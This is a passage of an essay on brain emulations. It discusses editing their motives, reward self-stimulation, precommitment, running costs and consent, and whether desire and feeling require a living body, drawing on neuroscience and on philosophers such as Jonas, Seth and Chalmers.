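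Shulman writes that such research might involve altering the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes, keeping the copies that performed best and deleting the others. He expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. If one alteration in 1,000 helped, researchers who tried 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), but they would also create nearly 3,000 copies whose alterations didn't help and in many cases did harm. They could still miss effects that took months to appear.

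### What crude adjustments do to people

Deep brain stimulation is probably the best human evidence about crude editing. Surgeons place an electrode in one region, and doctors adjust a few settings, such as voltage and pulse rate, until the patient improves. Damiaan Denys and colleagues (2010) stimulated the nucleus accumbens in 16 people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, and nine improved substantially.

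The treatment can also change desires that nobody meant to change. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man who had never been a great music lover but preferred the Rolling Stones. Some months after doctors began stimulating his nucleus accumbens, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

Correcting one problem can expose another. Stéphane Thobois and colleagues (2010) followed 63 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted to stimulate the subthalamic nucleus. The stimulation improved their movement, so doctors sharply reduced their dopamine drugs. About half of the patients then became apathetic, usually within months, apparently because their motivation still depended on the higher dose.

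Editing an emulation might cause fewer side effects than stimulating a brain with an electrode, because software can target cells more precisely. But even with that precision, Mantione's team would not have known which cells affected the man's taste in music.

### Rewarding itself

An emulation with access to its own settings could trigger feelings of reward directly, without doing the work that normally produces them. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. In later experiments, some rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague (1965) gave rats one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation, and some chose stimulation even though they were starving.

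Easy access to brain stimulation doesn't always lead to starvation. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer (1964) let rats stimulate themselves at any hour for weeks, and the animals still ate, slept and kept up their weight. But Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman who had an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain and used it all day. She neglected her family and got a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back.

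What an emulation did would depend on which setting it could change. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward is a fall in drive. Suppose the emulation has a food deficit of 20, so its drive is 400, and it can set the deficit to whatever it likes. Setting it to zero gives a reward of 400. To earn that reward again, it would first have to make itself hungry, at a cost of 400. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, alternating for ever would be worth

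400 − 400γ + 400γ² − … = 400/(1 + γ)

This is less than the 400 it would get by setting the deficit to zero and leaving it there. An emulation that could edit its needs would therefore satisfy them once and stop. If it could write the reward signal directly, without satisfying any need, it would have no such reason to stop. Olds and Milner's rats were probably closer to the second case.

In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms. He argues that a mind without a fixed purpose based on drives could become nihilistic, and that a mind needs a consistent reward system directed towards survival to last in a competitive world.

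### Locks outside the mind

Portenoy's patient was trying to restrain her later self when she asked her family to take the device away. The philosopher Jon Elster calls this *precommitment*. His best-known example is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains why people need such measures. He argues that they value a reward of size A after a delay D roughly as

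V = A/(1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day and someone can have a reward of 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later. Ten days before the earlier date, the rewards are worth 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and 100/14 ≈ 7.1, so the person plans to wait. On the day itself they are worth 50 and 100/4 = 25, so the person takes the smaller one. A person who foresees this change of mind has a reason to remove the option in advance. Ainslie (1974) found that even some pigeons learned to peck a key that took away a coming temptation.

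An exoself could enforce such decisions very reliably. An emulation could set it to block any change to the reward settings, charge a fee for each change or impose a delay. The delay would have to run on the emulation's own clock, because a day in outside time would feel like nearly three years to an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person, and like 12 minutes to one running 120 times slower. These restrictions would not weaken the desire, so the emulation might spend the whole delay wanting the change.

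The lock also has to hold when the emulation begs to open it, so either somebody else must have the key or the lock must open only at a set time. An employer with the key could use it for the employer's own purposes. In his later work, Elster warned that apparent self-binding in politics is often one group binding another. Copying could also blur the distinction between binding oneself and binding others. If an emulation accepts a lock and then makes 1,000 copies of itself, every copy will remember agreeing, but some may end up in jobs or circumstances where the lock harms them.

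### Paying for computing instead of finding food

An emulation that did nothing but reward itself would eventually run out of money. Hanson lists computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication among the things an emulation needs to subsist. The exoself could shut it down for an unpaid bill even if its simulated blood sugar was normal.

Let B be an emulation's savings, c its hourly cost at human speed and s its speed-up factor. If cost is proportional to speed, the savings last B/(cs) hours of outside time, and

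experienced time left = s × B/(cs) = B/c

If the emulation has savings of £240 and each hour of experience costs £1, it has 240 hours of experience left, whatever speed it runs at. Slowing down would let it survive longer in the outside world, perhaps until someone hired it, but would not give it more experience.

An emulation would need money instead of food to keep existing. Ghrelin acts on a mouse's hunger neurons whether or not the mouse knows what it needs, but no neuron detects a bank balance, so the emulation would have to read the figure and understand it. It would then act out of fear, pride or attachment to its plans, much as a well-fed person pays the rent. It could also ignore the figure, as people sometimes ignore bills. Builders could prevent this by making the body simulator release ghrelin when the balance fell, so that the emulation felt hungry.

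Running costs would shape the population of emulations even if no emulation felt pressure to cover them. Those that didn't earn enough to keep running would be shut down, while the others could afford more copies. In time, most emulations would be good at earning money, whatever their motives. Natural selection favoured hunger in a similar way, by removing animals that didn't eat enough. It would still be unclear whether shutdown would be a real loss to an emulation.

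### Who can agree to a change of motives?

Hanson suggests that a copy could agree to the terms of its life before it is created, including that its life will end when it can no longer pay. Strictly, the original would be the one consenting, since the copy would not yet exist. The copy would remember agreeing, but whether that is enough for consent depends partly on how its makers chose or altered it.

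Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, don't think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motives. They say designers should make minds that are likely to approve of their own creation, and should avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. But they warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard if designers have engineered it, or if one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. That warning applies to Caplan's docile workers, who might agree to anything because their owners chose them for agreeing.

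In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) worried that an emulation would have little protection, because its mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he also worried that early emulations might be brain-damaged, which would give their makers a duty of care, and that destroying a living person's brain to scan it could resemble assisted suicide. A volunteer can consent to the scan but can't know in advance what the copy will want or suffer.

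In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares an emulation to a person who has carried a hidden device since before birth. Whoever controls the device can change the person's personality or kill them at the press of a button. He argues that creating such a person would be acceptable if everyone with that power could be trusted never to abuse it. Since real people can't be trusted that far, he looks for institutions to protect emulations, and prefers several competing ones to a single central authority. An emulation that could get what it needs from many providers would depend less on the goodwill of any one.

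Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a harder case, an emulation called Emma. Her makers average the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjust the result by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years before she can think coherently. She has no earlier self with settled wishes whom anyone could have asked. Her makers then use safety techniques that include modifying her goals. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like hers, though they don't claim that doing so ethically is impossible.

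A copy of one person does have an earlier self to consult, and doctors have faced a related problem with a living patient. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. With it switched off, he could think clearly but was bedridden. His doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. An emulation's builders could likewise keep an unedited copy, show it how the edited copy had lived for a month and ask whether it wanted the change. But the edited copy would by then have a month of its own memories, and it might not want to give them up if the unedited copy said no.

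## Does wanting require a living body with something to lose?

When the man with Parkinson's disease told his doctors which life he wanted, they believed him, but some philosophers would not believe an emulation that did the same. They think only living things want anything, because a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and a program does not. If they are right, an emulation could ask for water, reach for the cup and drink without wanting the water.

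### Causes, stakes and feelings

People who hold this view often start from how much of an animal's behaviour depends on *metabolism*, the chemical reactions that turn food into energy and new body parts. But they may be making any of three claims:

- Metabolism causes animals to have desires.
- Metabolism makes things matter to an animal, so that food is good for it and poison is bad.
- Only something with a metabolism can feel a desire.

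The claim about causes is largely true of hunger and thirst, but it doesn't prove either of the other two. For most of history people heated their houses by burning something, but an electric heater warms a room just as well. Similarly, hunger could have evolved because animals need food and still arise in something that doesn't need any.

Living animals can be hungry without needing food. When Krashes and colleagues switched on the hunger neurons of well-fed mice, the mice worked hard for food. Many amputees feel an itch or a cramp in a foot they no longer have. But all these brains were alive, so neither case shows what a brain model would feel.

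Things may also matter to an organism that feels nothing. A bacterium lives on sugar and swims towards it, but few biologists think it feels hungry.

### Why life might be needed

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the classic argument connecting metabolism with concern in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying the same, an organism constantly replaces its own matter and lasts only as long as it can find more. "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence," he wrote (quoted in Seth 2025, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*). Jonas concluded that an organism has needs of its own, and a concern with its own survival, because it could fail at any moment.

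Jonas used the same idea against early researchers in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, who had described a target-seeking torpedo as having a purpose. He thought they had confused having a purpose with serving one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the navy that fired it, but has no need that hitting the ship would meet.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later made the idea more exact. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if it continually makes its own parts and the boundary that holds them together. A cell does this, while a car factory, in Seth's example, makes cars but not itself. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, adds that sugar is food only for an organism that can live on it.

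Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone gives a cell only two conditions, alive and dead. For things to go better or worse, the cell must also detect that it is drifting towards breakdown and correct this in time. He had earlier suggested that habits could give a system something to lose without depending on metabolism. A habit sustains itself, because each repetition makes the next more likely, but it can also die out. An emulation might therefore act to preserve its way of life even if it weren't biologically alive.

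These arguments make a good case that things can go well or badly for a cell. They are much less convincing about feelings, because a cell might detect danger and correct for it without feeling anything. Rupert, in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, says that appeals to bodily processes make no progress on the hard problem of why any physical process should come with experience. Seth himself doesn't claim that all living things are conscious. If metabolism isn't enough for feeling, an animal must need something more, presumably in its nervous system, and an emulation might copy that part. Whether the copy would produce feeling without a metabolism is still disputed.

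### What a brain in a vat would need

In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons remove a brain, keep it alive in a vat, and connect its nerves to a computer that imitates the signals the brain used to receive. Philosophers usually assume that the brain's experience would continue unchanged. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) works out what the vat would have to do.

The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses 20 percent of its energy, and each region's needs change from moment to moment. The vat would need a circulation that sent more blood to neurons as they became more active. It would also need a pump, a way to clean and replenish the fluid, and something like glands, because the brain controls its sugar supply partly by making the body release cortisol and adrenaline. To imitate sight, the computer would have to stimulate every fibre of the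 optic nerve in step with the eye movements the brain was commanding.

In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) argue that the minimal biological requirements for consciousness include a living body. They conclude that any working vat would be a "surrogate body", because the brain would regulate the vat as much as the vat regulated the brain. Together, the brain and vat would have to control the flow of matter and energy through themselves, and their own sensing and movement in the outside world. Thompson and Cosmelli also propose that consciousness belongs to this whole living system rather than to the brain.

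Cosmelli and Thompson's list of what the vat must do is convincing, but their larger conclusion doesn't follow from it. A mind can depend on something that isn't part of it, as a diver depends on an air tank. They discuss this objection, which they take from the philosopher Ned Block, and answer that brain and body affect each other too closely for anyone to remove the body and hold everything in the brain constant, so nobody can assume that the body only plays a supporting role.

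In 1963 Robert White and colleagues kept isolated monkey brains electrically active for hours by supplying them with blood from other monkeys. The donor monkeys acted as surrogate bodies, and nobody could tell whether the isolated brains were conscious, so the experiments don't refute Cosmelli and Thompson.

With an emulation, though, builders could do what Cosmelli and Thompson thought might be impossible. They could run it with its body simulator for an hour and record every signal the simulator sent to the brain model, then restart the brain model from the same saved state with the simulator off and play back the recording. If the software repeated its calculations exactly, including any random numbers, every modelled neuron would behave exactly as before. Anyone who thought the simulated body was part of the experience would have to say that the experience had changed, although nothing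 in the brain model had. They might accept that, because a recording, unlike the simulator, can't respond if the brain does something new.

An emulation would also need few of the things a vat must supply to a living brain. In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) point out that it would need no oxygen or nutrients, though they think it would still need a body through which to perceive and act. The vat argument is therefore a good reason to build a detailed body simulator, but it doesn't show that the body must be alive.

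### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers want to build machines that can come to harm. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) say they think an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own, to preserve itself, as living things do. They propose robots that regulate their own condition, drawing on work in soft robotics such as electronic skin that can locate damage and materials that repair themselves. They suggest that, under certain conditions, such a machine might acquire something akin to feelings. Damasio said in Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness* that conscious robots would need "a bit of vulnerability".

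Vulnerability and self-monitoring can't be enough by themselves. A phone dims its screen when its battery is low and shuts down when it overheats, but hardly anyone thinks it feels tired or hot. The proposal is more promising for an emulation, which would already have copies of the circuits that turn signs of damage into pain and fear in people.

Seth agrees that a robot could have real homeostasis, but says it still wouldn't produce itself. His case for a biological basis of consciousness begins with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals. Predictions about the outside world help an animal find out what is there, while predictions about its own body help keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth links emotions, which feel good or bad, to the predictions that help keep the body alive.

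Seth argues that the work of staying alive extends down to individual cells, because every neuron is also maintaining itself. Engineers can move a program to new hardware, but Seth doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does from what it is made of. He concludes that consciousness probably requires life, though not necessarily carbon-based life, and admits that his case is "not watertight". Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them without being alive.

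If Seth is right, an emulation wouldn't feel hunger, see colours or enjoy a joke. His argument gives no reason to think that an emulation could have conscious thoughts without felt desires.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Functionalism* defines each kind of mental state by what it does. For a functionalist, thirst is the state that a shortage of water normally causes, that makes drinks attractive, sends people to the kitchen if they believe there is water there, and goes away when they drink. On this view, anything in that state is thirsty, whatever its body is made of, so an accurate emulation would be thirsty if its body simulator sent the right signals.

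This definition accounts for what thirsty people do, but it doesn't explain why thirst feels like anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses a thought experiment to argue that the feeling would come with the function. Applied to thirst, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a robot has silicon chips in place of a thirsty woman's neurons, connected in the same way, but feels nothing.
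2. Engineers could turn the woman into that robot by replacing one neuron at a time. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did.
3. Her behaviour doesn't change, because her muscles go on receiving the same commands. She still says that her throat is dry and that she would love a drink.
4. Since she felt thirsty at the start and the robot feels nothing, the feeling must have disappeared somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
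5. If it disappeared suddenly, one neuron in 86 billion made all the difference, which is hard to believe.
6. If it faded, there was a time when she felt only slightly thirsty but sincerely insisted that she was desperate, although she was alert and reasoning normally. Chalmers finds that very implausible too.
7. The robot therefore probably feels as thirsty as she did.

Arithmetic shows why there is no third possibility. Let E(k) be the strength of the feeling after k replacements, with E(0) = 1 and E(N) = 0. The losses at all the steps must add up to the whole feeling:

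[E(0) − E(1)] + [E(1) − E(2)] + … + [E(N−1) − E(N)] = 1

If no single chip removes more than 1 percent of the feeling, then at some point she must have about half of it left. She would still describe her thirst in the same words as before.

In another version of the thought experiment, Chalmers imagines that engineers build a silicon copy of part of a thirsty woman's brain and let her switch between the copy and the original. If the two produced different feelings, her thirst could come and go each time she pressed the switch, and she would never notice.

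People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist they can see. But those patients usually have a fault in how they monitor or reason about their sight, while the woman's reasoning is intact. Seth reports Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion. If feelings depend on living cells, replacing the cells will change the feelings, and Seth adds that the woman needn't notice the change.

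Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to avoid the choice between consciousness vanishing suddenly and fading gradually. He suggests that consciousness may have borderline cases, and that the neural activity behind it may work as a whole that can't be divided into small contributions. He calls his reliance on the second assumption the greatest weakness of his reply. Chalmers's argument survives these objections fairly well, though it still rests on a judgement about what is plausible.

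The argument also needs another step to apply to an emulation, because the woman ends up with a separate chip for every neuron, while an emulation is usually software that simulates many neurons on each processor. Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that sharing processors makes no difference if the pattern of causes stays the same. Supporters of integrated information theory disagree, because the theory ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of the hardware.

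### Does the argument cover body chemistry?

Engineers could extend the replacement to the woman's glands and blood. Insulin pumps already do this crudely by taking over part of the pancreas's job. The engineers could fit devices to release each of her hormones, then replace the hormones and their receptors with numbers in a computer. If her remaining cells and chips behaved as before at every stage, so would she, and anyone who thought her thirst had vanished would again have to say at which stage. So the argument also covers chemistry, as long as the engineers reproduce all of its effects on the signals in her brain.

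Reproducing the brain's chemical signalling could be very hard. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Seth discusses, gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes. Chips that replaced neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Software could calculate how the gas spreads instead of physically detecting it, but only if modellers knew where it went and what it did there.

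Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that a drug can put a person to sleep without changing any connections between neurons. A copy with the right wiring but no neuromodulators would therefore not have the same functional organisation as the original brain, so Chalmers's argument would give no reason to think that it felt the same.

Another example in Seth's article is harder for functionalists to deal with. Some neurons may fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, according to a 2023 paper by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels. A chip replacing such a neuron can't suffer that damage, so firing wouldn't protect it from anything, but it would still have to fire at the same moments because other neurons respond to those spikes.

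A functionalist would regard that benefit as only maintenance, but Seth thinks it may be part of what makes the brain capable of feeling. Chalmers's thought experiment is a problem for Seth's view, because if protecting the cell mattered to the woman's thirst, her thirst could fade without affecting anything she said, did or remembered. Seth's best reply is that perfect replacements are impossible, so nobody should draw conclusions from imagining them. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with this, since the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness needs.

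### Storms, sums and cups

Seth thinks a simulated brain may fail to produce experience, just as "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." Some philosophers answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth replies that this assumes the simulated person can feel, which is what they need to show.

A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong post, answers better by pointing out that a simulated hurricane doesn't wet anyone, but a simulated calculator really does add. Rain has to be made of water, while a sum is correct whether a person works it out with beads or a computer does it with voltages. Functionalists think wanting is like adding, while Seth thinks feeling may depend on what a system is made of, as rain does.

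An emulation that controls a robot can also act outside the computer, for example by lifting a real cup of water. Its thirst would then have much the same effects outside the computer as the original person's. But a chess program can also move real pieces with a robot arm, so lifting a real cup is no evidence that the emulation feels thirsty.

Mandelbaum suggests that desire may require feeling. If so, he fears, emulations that felt nothing would have no motivation and would do nothing on their own, and would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. He seems to conflate two cases. If the emulation reproduces everything that moved the original's arm, its arm will move too, whether or not it feels anything. If it sits still, like a patient with abulia, the builders have probably left out something that affects its neurons, such as dopamine, and they can look for the fault.

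### Is a simulated famine a real danger?

Builders could give an emulation a simple simulated metabolism, in which a number called "energy" falls every hour and rises when the emulation eats. If the number reaches zero, the exoself deletes the emulation. A programmer could remove the danger by changing one line of code so that zero only displayed a warning. A living body starves without any such code, because its cells need energy to pump salts across their membranes, and they swell and die when the energy runs out.

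A more detailed simulation would not need a deletion rule, because the same equations that made its modelled neurons fire would also make them stop when their modelled fuel ran out. The computer would be unharmed, though, and somebody could reload the emulation from a backup.

That difference may not matter much for felt hunger. If a hospital could revive anyone who starved, people would presumably still feel hungry, so hunger doesn't seem to require the risk of permanent death. A follower of Jonas would answer that these people's cells would still be working to stay alive, unlike an emulation's modelled cells.

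A fire could destroy an emulation's hardware. A power cut would stop the emulation without necessarily killing it, since a program can resume from a saved state after a year, while a human brain suffers damage after a few minutes without oxygen. Some living things can also stop and restart, however. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos for years, and many develop normally once thawed.

Backups make permanent loss less likely without ruling it out. If an emulation has copies at three independent sites and each has a 1 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is

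0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The risk of losing every copy, and with them the emulation itself, is one in a million, while a healthy 30-year-old's risk of dying is roughly one in a thousand.

A bigger problem with grounding an emulation's desires in this danger is that the desires would be unrelated to it. The emulation would thirst for simulated water, while failed disks or unpaid bills could end its existence. Builders could connect its desires to the danger by making a failing disk feel like an injury and giving the emulation a robot to replace the disk.

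| System | Could really be destroyed | Detects the danger | Acts to prevent it | Makes its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Emulation that technicians look after | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emulation that feels disk failures and repairs them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The emulation that repairs its own disks comes close to what Man and Damasio propose, and it also adjusts what it does before it breaks down, as Di Paolo requires. It falls short of a bacterium only because it doesn't make its own parts. If it also ran the factories that made its chips and robots, that difference would shrink, and Thompson would have to decide whether a data centre with its own supply chain could count as alive.

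### What experiments could settle

Experiments could show how much metabolic detail an emulation needs to behave like the original. Builders could run one copy with the protective spikes and one without, then see which made the same choices as the person. If the copies behaved alike, those spikes would not be necessary for wanting in the sense of being moved to act. Neuroscientists could also replace small circuits in living animals with electronic ones to test whether replacements as good as Chalmers imagines are possible.

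No experiment of this kind could show whether a perfect replacement had feelings. The woman in Chalmers's case says the same things throughout by design, so her answers can't show whether he or Seth is right. A well-tested theory of consciousness might help, but researchers would have to test it on living beings, the only ones whose feelings they already have good reason to believe in.

Other disagreements concern what the word "desire" means. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and can't act but still hope for sun. If they have desires, a desire needn't be able to cause action. The Vulcans in Chalmers's thought experiment are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure or pain, so if they have desires, a desire needn't feel good or bad. More facts about the brain wouldn't settle either case, because people who agreed on all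 the facts could still use the word differently.

Which meaning of "wanting" matters depends on the decision. To predict whether a thirsty emulation will break into a locked kitchen, someone can study what drives it to act. But whether leaving it thirsty would be cruel depends largely on whether it feels thirst. Seth told Nautilus that he doesn't think simulating a brain on present computers would produce a conscious system, though he added that he might be wrong.
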